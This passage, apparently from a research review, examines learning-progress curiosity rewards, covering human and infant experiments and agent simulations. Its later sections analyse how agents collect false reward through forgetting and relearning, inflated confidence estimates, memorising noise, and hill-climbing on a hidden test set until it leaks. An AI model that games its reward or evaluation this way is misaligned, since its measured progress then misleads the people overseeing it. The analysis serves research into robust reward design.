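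De Boer and colleagues also tested whether infants whose looking followed information gain more closely had higher IQs at age three and a half. They found no relationship in their preregistered linear analysis. They did find one when they fitted a more flexible curve, but mainly among the third of infants most sensitive to information gain.

### Adults choosing what to learn

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 382 adults a choice of four activities, one of which was impossible to learn. Two of the authors, Oudeyer and Gottlieb, had helped to formulate the hypothesis. Each activity was a family of cartoon monsters, and the task was to guess which of two foods a monster liked:

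- In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food.
- In the second, they differed in two features, but only one mattered.
- In the third, the food depended on a combination of two features.
- In the fourth, the food was random every time.

After 15 compulsory guesses with each family, participants made 250 more, choosing the family each time. Ten and colleagues told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could choose as they liked.

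Participants who expected a test chose the random family 37% of the time, more than any other, although they should have neglected it if they were simply following their learning progress. They may have been following their instructions sensibly, since the test would cover all four families and this was the one they knew least about. Participants who did not expect a test chose the random family 23% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance, and preferred the easiest family, which they chose 33% of the time.

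To look for the influence of progress on individual choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family i a utility:

Uᵢ = w_PC × PCᵢ + w_LP × LPᵢ

PC is the proportion of correct guesses in the person's last 15 attempts at that family. LP is the absolute difference between the success rates in the first ten and the last nine of those attempts. In the model, a person is more likely to choose a family with higher utility. The weights w_PC and w_LP differ from person to person.

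Ten and colleagues compared this model with one based only on current performance, one based only on progress, and random choice. They scored each model by how well it fitted participants' choices, with a penalty for extra parameters. The model with both terms scored best for 71% of the participants who expected a test and 74% of those who did not.

This shows that progress helps to predict what people choose, but it doesn't show that people generally seek progress, because the weights could also be negative. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.06 for people who expected a test and 0.08 for the others, with a standard deviation of about 0.63 in both groups. Many people's choices were therefore related to progress, but some people favoured activities where their performance was changing and others avoided them.

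Ten and colleagues also compared participants whose choices depended mainly on progress with participants who mainly preferred activities with low scores. Those who followed progress were less drawn to the random family, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the other group. The hypothesis predicts this advantage, but the participants chose their own strategies, so better learners may have been more likely to follow progress.

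*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) tested 55 adults with a hiding game. Players guessed where a cartoon character would emerge from behind a hedge, and could switch between three characters at any time. One character's hiding places were widely scattered, another's shifted often, and the third fell in between. A model of the player's learning estimated the error on each trial, and learning progress was the error on the previous trial minus the error on the current one.

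Players were more likely to stay with a character when they were making progress, and each standard deviation of progress lowered the risk of leaving by about 12%. When choosing the next character, they favoured those that offered more progress, but novelty had a stronger effect, which faded as the game went on. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 children played a similar game, and their choices also depended on both progress and novelty.

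An earlier experiment found no such effect. Poli and colleagues report that in 2014, Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb let adults choose among 64 games and asked them how much they had improved. The adults' answers did not predict which games they played next. They moved from easier games to harder ones and preferred games they had not tried. Poli and colleagues suggest that people may be poor at reporting their own progress, which would explain why the effect appears when progress is estimated with models but not when people report it themselves.

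### Adults in front of a noisy television

The strongest evidence that novelty drives exploration comes from an experiment that resembles the noisy-TV problem. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 57 adults searched for money by moving through a network of images. Each image offered three actions. Most actions led to a fixed next image, but one part of the network contained 50 images, and moves among them were random. This part held no money, and people could leave it with a single action.

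Participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach a goal five times. But each participant kept finding the same goal, and its value varied between participants. Those who had found only 2 francs spent the most time in the random part, and their searches did not get shorter over the next four rounds. Some participants kept exploring the random part even after finding the 4-franc goal, when they had nothing more to gain.

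An agent that seeks information gain eventually loses interest in such a place, but one that seeks novelty or surprise does not. Of these three drives, novelty best explained the participants' decisions. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study from the same group, also found that novelty guided people until they first reached a reward, while surprise affected how fast they learned.

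This counts against the idea that people reliably abandon noise once they have nothing left to learn from it. But the participants were looking for money and knew that better goals existed, so they kept searching partly in the hope of finding one. Ten and colleagues offered no such reward. In addition, Modirshanechi and colleagues compared novelty with information gain, not with a fall in prediction error.

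### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Learners often improve fastest when an activity is moderately difficult for them. For example, someone who starts at 50% correct and ends near 100% may improve fastest somewhere in between. A person who follows progress will therefore often seem to prefer moderate difficulty. Ten and colleagues found that the people who learned most chose moderately difficult activities on average, and suggest that this preference may come from following progress.

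Their model comparison cannot rule out the reverse. The term for current performance can represent a preference for high scores or for low ones, but not for scores in the middle. The progress term may partly capture that preference, because it also responds to chance. Someone guessing at random would show average "progress" of roughly 0.14, the same as someone whose success rate rises by 2.5 percentage points with every attempt. These chance changes shrink as success approaches 100%. The two terms together can therefore fit the choices of someone who prefers medium difficulty and pays no attention to progress. A stricter test would include a preference for medium difficulty as a separate model.

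The researchers also measured different things:

| Experiment | What counted as learning |
|---|---|
| Infants watching shapes | Change in a model's estimates after each trial |
| Adults guessing monsters' food | Change in success rate over 15 attempts, up or down |
| Adults finding hidden characters | Previous error minus current error |

The last measure is high whenever a close guess follows a bad miss. Players may have stayed with a character just because their latest guess was close, and the analysis could not rule this out because it had no separate term for the current error. The measures also differ in that a drop in performance counts as progress in the monster game but against it in the hiding game. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for ignoring the sign of the change and call for experiments that could show which version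 people use.

Differences between individuals are a further difficulty. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* warns that group averages can hide the mechanisms at work in individuals. In the monster experiment, for example, the weights varied widely between people.

### Curiosity about a single question

Even if people do follow their progress, this may not be what they mean by curiosity. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, argue that rewards such as learning progress are poorly aligned with the curiosity of people and animals. They are concerned with specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, such as how a dark stain in a detective story got onto the wall. They list five properties:

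- It directs a person towards whatever would answer the question.
- It stops when the person finds the answer.
- People seek out situations that will make them curious.
- It fades when something else takes their attention.
- Over time, it builds on what the person already knows.

Ady and colleagues illustrate this with a reader who finishes a novel and goes back to the bookshop for another. The reader doesn't want the same book again, because they now know the answers to its questions, but they have learned to value the shop as a source of new questions. A reader who learns who the murderer was should stop wondering at once, whereas IAC has no representation of a question, and its reward may continue for dozens of visits after the robot has learned everything in a region.

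Experiments with people and monkeys support parts of this description. Ady and colleagues cite work by Golman and others, in which people who had failed to solve a puzzle worked harder to get the solution when it was offered immediately than when it was offered a day later. They could learn the same amount either way, so learning progress alone does not explain the difference. Oudeyer and colleagues describe monkeys that preferred a signal telling them whether a large or a small reward was coming, although it did not change the reward. They still preferred the signal after learning what it meant, when they could use it to find out which reward was coming but had no new rule to learn from it.

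Oudeyer and colleagues had offered a partial answer to this kind of objection in 2016, arguing that prediction errors can concern facts and ideas as well as sights and sounds, so closing a gap in one's knowledge also counts as learning progress. That would explain why an answer is rewarding, but not how a person chooses a question and plans how to answer it. Ten and colleagues distinguish momentary curiosity from the sustained interest that leads someone to practise an activity for a long time, and their experiment studies sustained interest. On this view, progress might explain why a reader keeps returning to detective stories, while specific curiosity might explain why they keep reading a particular one.

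Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with three of the five properties. It moved about a grid containing places that made it curious and targets that satisfied its curiosity. It went straight to each target and gradually came to prefer the places where its curiosity arose. The designers specified both the places and the targets, so the agent did not have to work out which questions were worth asking. Some psychologists think that people judge this by how much they expect to learn. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* cites work by Liquin and Lombrozo, who found that curiosity depends partly on whether a person expects to learn by exploring further. A person can expect to learn about a question they have never explored, for which there is no past progress to measure.

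## Does the reward keep an agent on what it can learn?

A reward for learning progress steers an agent away from what it has mastered and from what it cannot learn, because by definition neither earns any reward. Supporters claim that this leaves the agent with what it can learn, but that does not follow, because an agent can avoid every task it cannot learn and still miss a learnable one on which it has not yet made progress. *Active learning and artificial curiosity*, a summary of work by Oudeyer's group, also claims that seeking learning progress is significantly more efficient than seeking novelty or surprise in large real-world settings.

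### What the claim assumes

For the reward to lead an agent to everything it can learn, three premises have to hold:

1. The agent can observe its progress. It needs at least two measurements of its error on the same kind of task, with little enough noise for a difference to show.
2. Recent progress predicts future progress. The reward looks back, whereas the agent needs to know what the next try will bring.
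3. Early effort already pays. A learnable task has to show some improvement within the first few tries, before the agent turns elsewhere.

The second premise can fail in two ways. If an agent suddenly masters a task, its recent record overstates how much it will still improve, and it stays too long. If it is close to a breakthrough, the record understates how much it will improve, and it leaves too early. Staying too long wastes some tries, but an agent that leaves too early may never learn the task.

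### When taking the biggest gain is the best rule

Lopes and Oudeyer (2012), in *The Strategic Student Approach for Life-Long Exploration and Learning*, imagined a student who has several topics to learn and wants the highest mean score. The student must choose how to divide the available time among the topics, which learning method to use for each, or both. They showed that under certain conditions the student does best by going from easier topics to more complex ones. The problem is tractable under submodularity, a general form of diminishing returns in which an hour of study never adds more to the score than it would have added earlier. For more general cases, they proposed an algorithm that estimates learning progress during study and approximates the best schedule, with weaker guarantees.

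When returns diminish on every task, an agent learns the most by always taking the largest gain on offer. Suppose task A starts with an error of 100 that falls by 10% with each try, giving gains of 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 and 6.6. Task C starts with an error of 16 that halves with each try, giving gains of 8, 4, 2 and 1. An agent with six tries that always takes the largest gain collects 10, 9, 8.1, 8, 7.3 and 6.6, or 49 in total. These are the six largest gains across both tasks, so no schedule can do better. The same holds for any number of tries, so the agent doesn't need to know how much time it has.

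Heidari, Kearns and Roth, in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, studied options whose payoffs only fall with use. They proved that an agent that doesn't know the next payoffs, and always chooses the option whose last payoff was largest, loses at most one maximal payoff per option compared with the best possible schedule, however long it continues. They had in mind hired workers who lose interest in a task, but the proof also applies if the payoff is the fall in a learner's error. If the agent misreads its payoffs, the possible loss grows with every step.

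The example also assumes that the tasks are independent. If practice on A made C easier, the list of gains for C would change as the agent worked, and choosing the largest available gain might no longer be best.

A further assumption is that the agent's skills add up. *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (Rao, 2026) shows that the best way to divide practice depends on this assumption. With diminishing returns and a score that sums all skills, the best division is the one at which an extra hour would bring the same gain on every practised skill. An agent that keeps choosing the largest gain moves towards that point. Suppose that x hours of practice give a skill level of √x, and that the agent has 16 hours. Four hours on each of four skills brings each to level 2, for a total of 8, while 16 hours on one skill brings it to level 4. If only the agent's best skill counts, practising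 one skill is better, because it reaches level 4 instead of 2, even though the learning curves are the same. An agent rewarded for the sum of its progress would still spread its practice.

### A task that pays late

Now suppose tasks A and B both start with an error of 1. The error on A falls by 10% with each try. The error on B stays at 1 for 50 tries, then falls by 0.1 with each try, reaching zero after ten more.

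An agent chooses between two tasks, A and B, and always takes the one on which it has recently improved most. It tries each once, improving by 0.1 on A and not at all on B, so it returns to A. Its gains on A keep shrinking but never reach zero, and its recorded progress on B stays at zero while it is away, so it never tries B again. After 120 tries, its error is practically zero on A and still 1 on B. An agent that alternated between the tasks would by then have errors of 0.002 on A and 0 on B.

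Random choices eventually get the agent through the flat stretch, but slowly. If it acts at random 10% of the time and splits those choices evenly, it tries B on one step in 20, so the roughly 50 tries it needs take about 50 × 20 = 1,000 steps.

| Rule for choosing | Steps until B has had 50 tries |
|---|---|
| Always the task with more recent progress | never |
| The same, with 10% random choice | about 1,000 |
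| The same, with 35% random choice, as in IAC | about 290 |
| Strict alternation | 100 |

Most of the 1,000 steps go to A, where the error had already fallen to 0.005 after 50 tries. The agent stays because it chooses any gain, however small, over none. A softer rule avoids this by making the probability of choosing a task increase smoothly with its progress. If the probabilities are proportional to exp(progress/0.01), the agent concentrates on A for about 20 tries, then shifts gradually towards choosing evenly, and gets through B's flat stretch after about 130 steps.

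The softer rule wastes tries when some tasks can't be learned. Add eight tasks on which the error never falls, and an agent that chooses evenly will spend 400 tries on them while giving B its 50. Until its 51st try, B has the same record as those eight, so an agent that goes by progress alone can't single it out for more practice. With the 10% rule, B now gets one step in 100, and its flat stretch takes about 5,000 steps.

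Whether leaving B alone is a mistake depends on how many tries the agent has. With fewer than 60 in all, no schedule beats spending them all on A. With diminishing returns, by contrast, the same rule was best for any number of tries. Heidari and colleagues point out that always taking the highest payoff can perform very badly when payoffs rise with use, because the best option may start out as the worst and never get a second try. They left open whether any algorithm could guarantee a small loss when payoffs first rise and then fall, as the gains on B do.

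### Unlearnable for whom, and when?

A flat learning record shows only that the learner has not improved so far with its present skills. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gives the example of a baby of eight or nine months who wants a box of sweets on top of some kitchen furniture. The baby cannot stand, does not know what a tool is, and sees chairs as obstacles. It could crawl to the furniture and reach for the box forever without getting closer to a solution. A few months later, the child may be able to push a chair into place and climb it.

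More practice at the task won't help the baby, because the task needs other skills first. A progress reward suits this case better than task B, where patience alone would have been enough, provided that the missing skills bring progress of their own. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) illustrates the ideal case. A program chooses training tasks for a learner according to the slope of its learning curves. The learner starts to improve at each task once it has mastered the one before, so the program moves along the chain to the last task, which the learner could not have done at all at the start.

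The agent still has to detect that the next task has become learnable, because its past attempts at that task showed no progress. If it picks between the two tasks at random 10% of the time, it returns to the next task after about 20 steps on average. Task B took 1,000 steps because the agent also had to practise through the plateau.

Oudeyer describes a humanoid robot that went through such a chain. Around it were objects including two joysticks, a remote-controlled toy crane and a ball out of its reach, as well as things it could not control, such as another robot. To move the ball, it had to push a joystick with its hand so that the crane hit the ball, but it started with no concept of a tool or of objects affecting one another. If it had been rewarded only for moving the ball, it would have had to find this whole sequence by accident. Instead, it set itself many goals and practised the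 ones it was improving on. It first practised moving its hand, which sometimes knocked a joystick. It then practised with the joysticks, which moved the crane, and within a few hours it could move the ball.

This was possible because each link in the chain was a separate goal that the robot could improve at, and because the robot also learned from side effects, so an attempt to move its hand could count as practice with the joystick. Without these two features, the robot would have seen no progress with the ball and no sign that any was coming. A robot that picked its goals at random would also have knocked the joystick now and then, so the chain of discoveries alone does not show how much the progress measure contributed.

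### Fourteen rewards and a moving target

Schmidhuber's tenfold speed-up in 1991 and Oudeyer and colleagues' 2.6-fold speed-up in 2007 were both gains over random choice. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) instead compared 14 intrinsic rewards with one another. The agent had several numbers to predict and could observe one of them per step. Each number had its own simple learner, which moved its prediction a fraction of the way (the step size) towards each new observation. A second learner chose which number to observe next so as to maximize the intrinsic reward. The agent's score was its average error over all the numbers.

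The simplest problem had one constant number, two that varied randomly around fixed averages, and one that drifted. A good agent would learn the constant quickly, take somewhat longer to learn the averages of the two random numbers, and then mostly watch the drifting one, because there is always more to learn about it. Linke and colleagues tested more than 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings across their experiments, running each 200 times.

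One of the rewards was a version of Oudeyer and Kaplan's, which compares the average squared error in two windows of time. With fixed step sizes, it produced the desired behaviour for only one of the 12 pairs of window settings. Most of the others led the agent to choose evenly or to watch the noise. The successful setting stopped working when Linke and colleagues changed the method of choosing actions. That setting also depended on learners that adapted slowly, which kept the overall error higher than necessary.

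This is weaker evidence against IAC than it looks, because the tested version rewards the size of the change in error, whether the error rose or fell. Chance changes therefore cannot cancel out as they do in IAC. But keeping the sign would not have solved the problem of the drifting number. Suppose an agent always predicts the last value it saw. The number drifts with a variance of 0.1 per step, so if the agent looks at every step, its squared error averages 0.1. It has to keep learning to stay at that level, yet its learning progress is zero. If it looks away for 100 steps, the expected squared error grows to 10, and the agent can then earn a reward by bringing the error back down. A reward for falling error therefore favours an agent that neglects the number and then relearns it over one that keeps its predictions accurate.

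The results changed when the learners adjusted their own step sizes. Linke and colleagues used a method called Autostep, which raises the step size when successive errors tend to have the same sign, as they do when a prediction lags behind a moving target, and lowers it when the sign keeps changing, as it does with noise. They call a learner that regulates itself in this way introspective. The best reward was then one of the simplest, the size of the latest change in the learner's prediction:

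weight change = step size × |prediction error|

| Number to predict | Step size | Prediction error | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | stays high | falls to zero | falls to zero |
| Noisy | falls | stays high | becomes small |
| Drifting | stays high | stays above zero | stays above zero |

Both factors stay high only for the drifting number. Because the learner already separates noise from change, the reward does not need to do so. With fixed step sizes, the same reward drew the agent to the noise.

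The next table gives the average error for five of the rewards with self-adjusting learners.

| Reward | What it pays for | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change | Latest change in the prediction | 0.108 |
| Normalized error | Recent average error relative to its usual spread | 0.109 |
| Uncertainty change | Change in the variance of the prediction | 0.110 |
| Error derivative | Change in average error between two windows | 0.124 |
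| Squared error | Latest squared error | 0.292 |

The error-derivative agent chose almost evenly among the four numbers, whatever its window settings, so its error is roughly what even choice would produce. That is only about 15% more error than with the best reward, whereas seeking the largest error produces nearly three times as much as the best reward. All these errors were about half those of the agents with fixed step sizes. In this problem, improving the learners reduced error more than choosing the best of the leading rewards.

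Linke and colleagues therefore added a problem with eight numbers, three of which kept changing, and ran the agent 400 times with each reward. Weight change produced the lowest error and clearly beat even choice. A reward for Bayesian surprise, which approximates information gain, did worse than even choice because the agent spent nearly all its time on a number that made occasional large jumps. The approximation wrongly assumed that the observations followed a bell curve.

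These problems leave out much of what a robot faces. The agent could reach any number in one step, and learning about one never helped with another. Linke and colleagues think the approach would scale to larger systems but say they can't know how well it would work there.

### Eight objects, four of them out of reach

Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2013), in *Which is the best intrinsic motivation signal for learning multiple skills?*, wanted to test rewards on an agent with a body and skills to learn. They objected that the strategic-student analysis was abstract and assumed that the student knew its learning curves in advance. The proof of the best schedule does make that assumption, but the algorithm that Lopes and Oudeyer proposed estimates progress as the student learns.

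Santucci and colleagues simulated an arm with two joints and eight objects for it to touch. In preliminary tests, two objects took fewer than 2,000 trials to learn and two took more than 20,000. The other four were out of reach. The arm had a separate controller for each object, and a selector decided which one to train in each trial. The researchers measured how many trials the system needed to reach an average success rate of 95% on the four objects within reach, up to a limit of 400,000. They tested several predictors, and with each one they rewarded the selector with either the prediction error or the improvement in that error between two successive periods of 40 time steps. They ran each combination of predictor and reward 180 times, spread over nine learning rates.

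A world model that predicted the arm's next position gave poor results with either reward. When the selector's reward was the model's error, the final success rate was 91%, compared with 93% for random choice. When the reward was improvement in the error, even the best run did no better than random choice. The model could find something new to predict while the arm flailed at an object it would never touch, so its errors were a poor guide to which skill needed practice. Rewarding progress in prediction kept the agent on what it could learn to predict, but Santucci and colleagues wanted it to learn skills.

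The best signal came from a much simpler predictor. Its only input was which object the selector had chosen, and it estimated the probability P that the arm would touch that object. The selector received a reward of 1 − P after a success and nothing after a failure. With this error signal, the system reached 95% after about 130,000 trials on average. Rewarding improvement with the same predictor was slower on average and more sensitive to the learning rate, though it took only about 150,000 trials at its best setting.

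Rewarding error worked here because the signal gives no reward for an unreachable object, which never brings a success, and almost none for a mastered one, where P is close to 1. The signal would fail on an object that the arm could touch only half the time, however well it moved. Once P had settled at 0.5, the average reward would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per trial, and the selector would keep choosing that object. None of the eight objects behaved like that. The experiment shows that rewarding error can beat rewarding progress when unlearnable tasks always fail, but it does not test the random successes that Santucci and colleagues give as the reason for rewarding improvement.

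Rewarding improvement did help systems with weaker predictors. Some of these predictors kept making errors about an object long after the arm had mastered it, so a reward for error kept the selector on that object and the system never reached 95%. Because the errors were constant, the reward for improvement was zero, so the selector moved on and the system reached 95%. A progress reward can therefore make up for a predictor that never learns to expect success, but it is less necessary when the predictor closely follows the agent's skill.

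### How much there is to gain

Rao proves that equal practice is the best schedule if all tasks have the same learning curve with diminishing returns and the overall score is the sum of the task scores. An agent can practice equally by taking turns between tasks, without measuring anything, and a progress reward can at most match that result.

The more the tasks differ, the more an agent can gain from choosing well. If the preliminary times still hold, a perfect selector for the arm would need a little over 40,000 trials, nearly all of them on the two hard objects. Random choice gives each object an eighth of the trials, so it would need over 160,000, about four times as many, to practise the hard ones as much. Runs with the best signal averaged 130,000 trials, and the fastest took about 50,000. The gain can be far larger where almost everything is quick to learn and the rest is hard to reach,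 as in the larger of the two test worlds from 1995.

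## When is an agent rewarded for progress that is not real or not useful?

Choosing tasks by learning progress helps only if the measured progress is real and useful. Oudeyer and colleagues removed one source of false reward, the switch from a hard activity to an easy one, by comparing errors only among similar situations. Other sources remain, and they are systematic, whereas random measurement errors tend to cancel out over time. An agent that maximizes its reward will therefore return to these sources.

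### Forgetting and relearning

A neural network stores everything it learns in the same set of weights, so training it on one activity can undo what it has learned about another. Suppose one network predicts the results of two activities, A and B, and each visit to one lowers its error to 0.2 while the other's error rises back to 0.8. If the reward is the fall in error between the start and end of a visit, the agent can earn 0.6 per visit indefinitely by alternating between A and B.

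| Visit | Error on A afterwards | Error on B afterwards | Reward, visited activity only | Reward, both activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, to B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3, to A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4, to B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Penalizing rises in error does not help here, because A gets worse while the agent is measuring only B. IAC and Schmidhuber's confidence module do detect the loss on the next visit to A, because both record earlier errors. The higher errors first produce a negative reward, which relearning then offsets. But an IAC robot goes where its recent progress is highest, so it tends to avoid a region where it has just detected a loss, even though it could relearn a lot there. Some later systems reward the absolute size of the change instead.

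Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove a condition under which forgetting and relearning can never pay. (Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop working once someone optimizes it.) They set aside a fixed collection of test data that the agent cannot train on or alter, and reward each fall in the model's error E on it. Rises count as losses. Over T updates, the rewards add up to

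(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_T₋₁ − E_T) = E₀ − E_T

When the rewards for changes in prediction error are added up, the intermediate errors cancel, so the total is zero for a model that ends with the same error it started with. The errors no longer cancel if the program sets negative rewards to zero. Mittal and Gupta made a model cycle between better and worse states. The signed rewards added up to −0.07, the model's true change, but the total was 1.42 with the negative rewards removed.

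Each remedy for forgetting has a drawback. Separate experts, as in IAC, cannot overwrite one another, but what the robot learns in one region then doesn't improve its predictions in the next. Schmidhuber in effect proposed replay, which is training on stored examples along with new ones, in 2008, since his model improves itself on a copy of the entire history. This takes more computation as the agent ages. Testing on the whole history reveals forgetting as soon as it happens, but takes so long that his own systems tested only parts of it, and an agent loses no reward for forgetting the untested parts. A fixed test set takes the same amount of computation at any age, but someone has to choose it, and the agent gets no reward for learning what it leaves out. This is a serious limitation for a robot meant to discover activities nobody foresaw.

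### Confidence mistaken for knowledge

In Schmidhuber's 1991 system, the reward c(t) − c′(t) is computed from the confidence module's estimate of the world model's error, not from the error itself. Suppose the estimate for a random situation starts at c₀ and moves a fraction α of the way towards each new error, and the errors stay around e. The average reward for a visit is then α(c − e), where c is the current estimate, and the rewards over many visits add up to about c₀ − e. If the initial estimate was too high, the agent receives this total even though the model has learned nothing.

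The table gives the undiscounted totals for the red and blue boxes. The model's error falls from 6 to 0 for the red box and stays around 8 for the blue box.

| First estimate | Total reward, red box | Total reward, blue box |
|---|---|---|
| 12 for both boxes | 12 | 4 |
| The first error in that box | 6 | 0 |
| 0 for both boxes | 0 | −8 |

With a first estimate of 12 and α = 0.1, the blue box gives rewards of about 0.40, 0.36 and 0.32 on the first three looks, and roughly nine tenths of its total reward within 22 looks. The red box still gives more. But a new blue box gives more reward in total than a situation where the module's estimate is already correct and the model could still lower its error by 3. An agent surrounded by many separate sources of noise could spend a long time on them, one after another. Using a neural network as the confidence module would shorten that time, because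 the network could apply what it learned about one noisy situation to similar ones.

An optimistic starting estimate of 0 is no better. The estimate first has to rise by as much as it later falls, so the agent earns nothing overall for learning the red box's pattern.

Starting from the first measured error, as in the middle row, removes the fault, but the agent then gets no reward for its first visit to each situation. One measurement is also a poor guide in a noisy place. A blue box that happened to produce an error of 9 at first would give the agent a false reward of about 1.

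Schmidhuber's alternative network H, which predicts how the world model's output will change, does not need estimates of reliability but has a similar weakness. The reward is |H|. If H starts at h for a random situation and moves a fraction α of the way towards each observed change, its expected output shrinks towards zero and the rewards add up to about |h|/α. Schmidhuber wanted H to learn slowly, which means a small α and a larger total. With α = 0.01, a first output of 0.1 gives a total reward of about 10. Starting H at zero solves this, but then the agent gets no reward anywhere until H has been trained on a change in the model's output.

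Some such corrections are real progress. Suppose the world model itself predicts probabilities and gives heads a 90% chance on a fair coin. Its average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the result, is 1.74 bits per toss. A model that gives heads a 50% chance has a loss of 1 bit. The improvement of 0.74 bits comes from learning that the coin is fair, even though the model still can't predict which side will land up next. Mittal and Gupta prove that, on their fixed test set, the total reward from a random source can never exceed this gap between the starting loss and the entropy, however long the agent watches. In the 1991 system, by contrast, only the confidence module improves, and the world model predicts the noise as badly as before.

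### Progress on data the model has already seen

Testing a model on the same observation before and after training on it can still reward memorizing noise, as it would with the nearest-neighbour learner.

Mittal and Gupta measured how far such scores can mislead. Their models learned to transform grids of coloured cells according to hidden rules. Progress scored on the stream of data the model was learning from added up to between 29 and 30. On the fixed test set, the same models improved by about 0.73, roughly a fortieth as much. The two figures hardly changed when Mittal and Gupta moderately biased the choice of training data, so the gap can appear even if the agent does not select data that inflates its score. With the strongest bias they tried, performance on the test set got slightly worse.

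Schmidhuber's answer is to measure progress by the reduction in total description length, which includes the size of the model as well as the data encoded with it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) apply this to neural network training in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. While the network only memorizes, each bit added to its weights saves about one bit in the description of the data, so the total description length stays about the same. When the network finds a regularity that covers many examples, the total falls. They note that learning progress and information gain, as usually defined, ignore the size of the model.

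The bits in a network's weights are hard to count. Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention an approximation called prequential coding, in which the program records the model's loss on each example before training on it, as IAC does, and adds up these losses. Memorizing an example therefore can't lower the loss recorded for it. But an agent that is rewarded at every step needs a measure of each update, and the sum is awkward to use for this because it covers a whole course of training.

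A hidden test set avoids the counting as long as it stays hidden. Training on the test set spoils it. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, a model that trained on its 24 test examples appeared to improve by 2.39 but got worse by 1.50 on fresh examples. The reward itself also leaks information about the test set. They let a program make up to 8,000 attempts at changing a model, and after each attempt it saw only the model's score on 200 hidden examples. By keeping the changes that raised the score, the program gained 3.24 more on those examples than on fresh ones, about twice the excess their theory allows for a test set of that size. This happened in all 20 runs.

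The attack always worked on test sets of up to 800 examples and never on sets of 3,200 or more. With 200 examples, it failed if the program received rounded scores, a single score at the end, or scores from a freshly drawn sample each time. Rounding and single scores suit an examination better than a learning-progress reward, because an agent that learns in small steps would have most of its progress rounded to zero, and one that gets a single score at the end cannot tell which of its actions helped.

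Even a large test set works only for a limited learner. Mittal and Gupta's guarantee is that false reward never exceeds 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between test score and true performance among all the models that the agent could reach. For N possible models and n test examples, with losses between 0 and R, they use the standard bound

Δ ≤ R√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

which holds with probability 1 − δ. With a million possible models, 512 examples, R = 4.6 and δ = 0.05, the agent could still earn about 1.2 for nothing. The bound is cautious, and quadrupling the test set halves it. It does not grow with the agent's lifetime, because only the first and last scores matter. But for a network large enough to memorize the test set, it guarantees nothing useful.

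### Endless trivia

An agent can also be rewarded for progress that is real and correctly measured but not useful. The agent among the red boxes receives an average reward of 1.5 per look for as long as the supply lasts, whether or not the patterns help with anything else. The reward gives it no incentive to switch to a harder subject that brings 1 per look, however useful that subject is.

The way an agent groups its experience determines how long it is rewarded for learning trivia. An IAC robot that put all the red boxes in one region would soon stop being rewarded for them, because it learns each box without getting better at red boxes in general, and its average error over a series of new boxes stays at 3. An agent that keeps a separate record for each box earns the full reward for every new one. Wide regions therefore give some protection against rewarding trivia, but their averages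 can also hide real progress on a single object.

An agent can also be rewarded for memorizing facts that have no pattern. Suppose a machine shows cards, each with a name and a random four-digit number, and repeats every card several times. An agent rewarded for reducing its error on each card can keep collecting reward as long as new cards arrive. If progress is instead measured by the reduction in description length, an agent that memorizes each card at first sight gains nothing, because a number takes about 13 bits whether the agent stores it in its model or in its list of observations. A slower learner still gains something, because it records the same number several times in its observations before storing it once in its model. Under this measure, an agent can also still be rewarded for an endless supply of small patterns like those in the red boxes.

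Schmidhuber ignores usefulness on the assumption that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help an agent to predict the future and solve externally set tasks. He leaves aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. The assumption is plausible for a baby in a room, since most of what it can learn there is about objects and forces it will meet again. It is much less plausible for an agent with access to a program that generates puzzles. Even harmless puzzles take time that the agent could spend on something useful.

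Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish two kinds of progress, which could help separate useful progress from trivia. A new object may contain regularities of its own, which bring local progress, or it may lead to a shorter description of what the agent already knew. They find the second kind the most interesting, but both kinds save bits, and the formula for compression progress rewards every saved bit equally. An agent rewarded only for savings on its older memories would ignore most trivia, but it would also ignore the beginnings of any new subject, before it had anything to connect them to.

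The remaining remedies add an outside judgement of what is valuable. An extrinsic reward can do this, but designers turn to curiosity mainly where extrinsic rewards are rare. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that an agent earns more for compressing what it reads in books or images of human faces. Looks calls the result somewhat less elegant but perhaps more practical. Other researchers use a language model to estimate which tasks people would find worthwhile, although Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that people and machines may not make progress on the same things. All of these remedies require someone to say what matters, and the learning-progress reward was attractive partly because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

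### An encrypted message and its key

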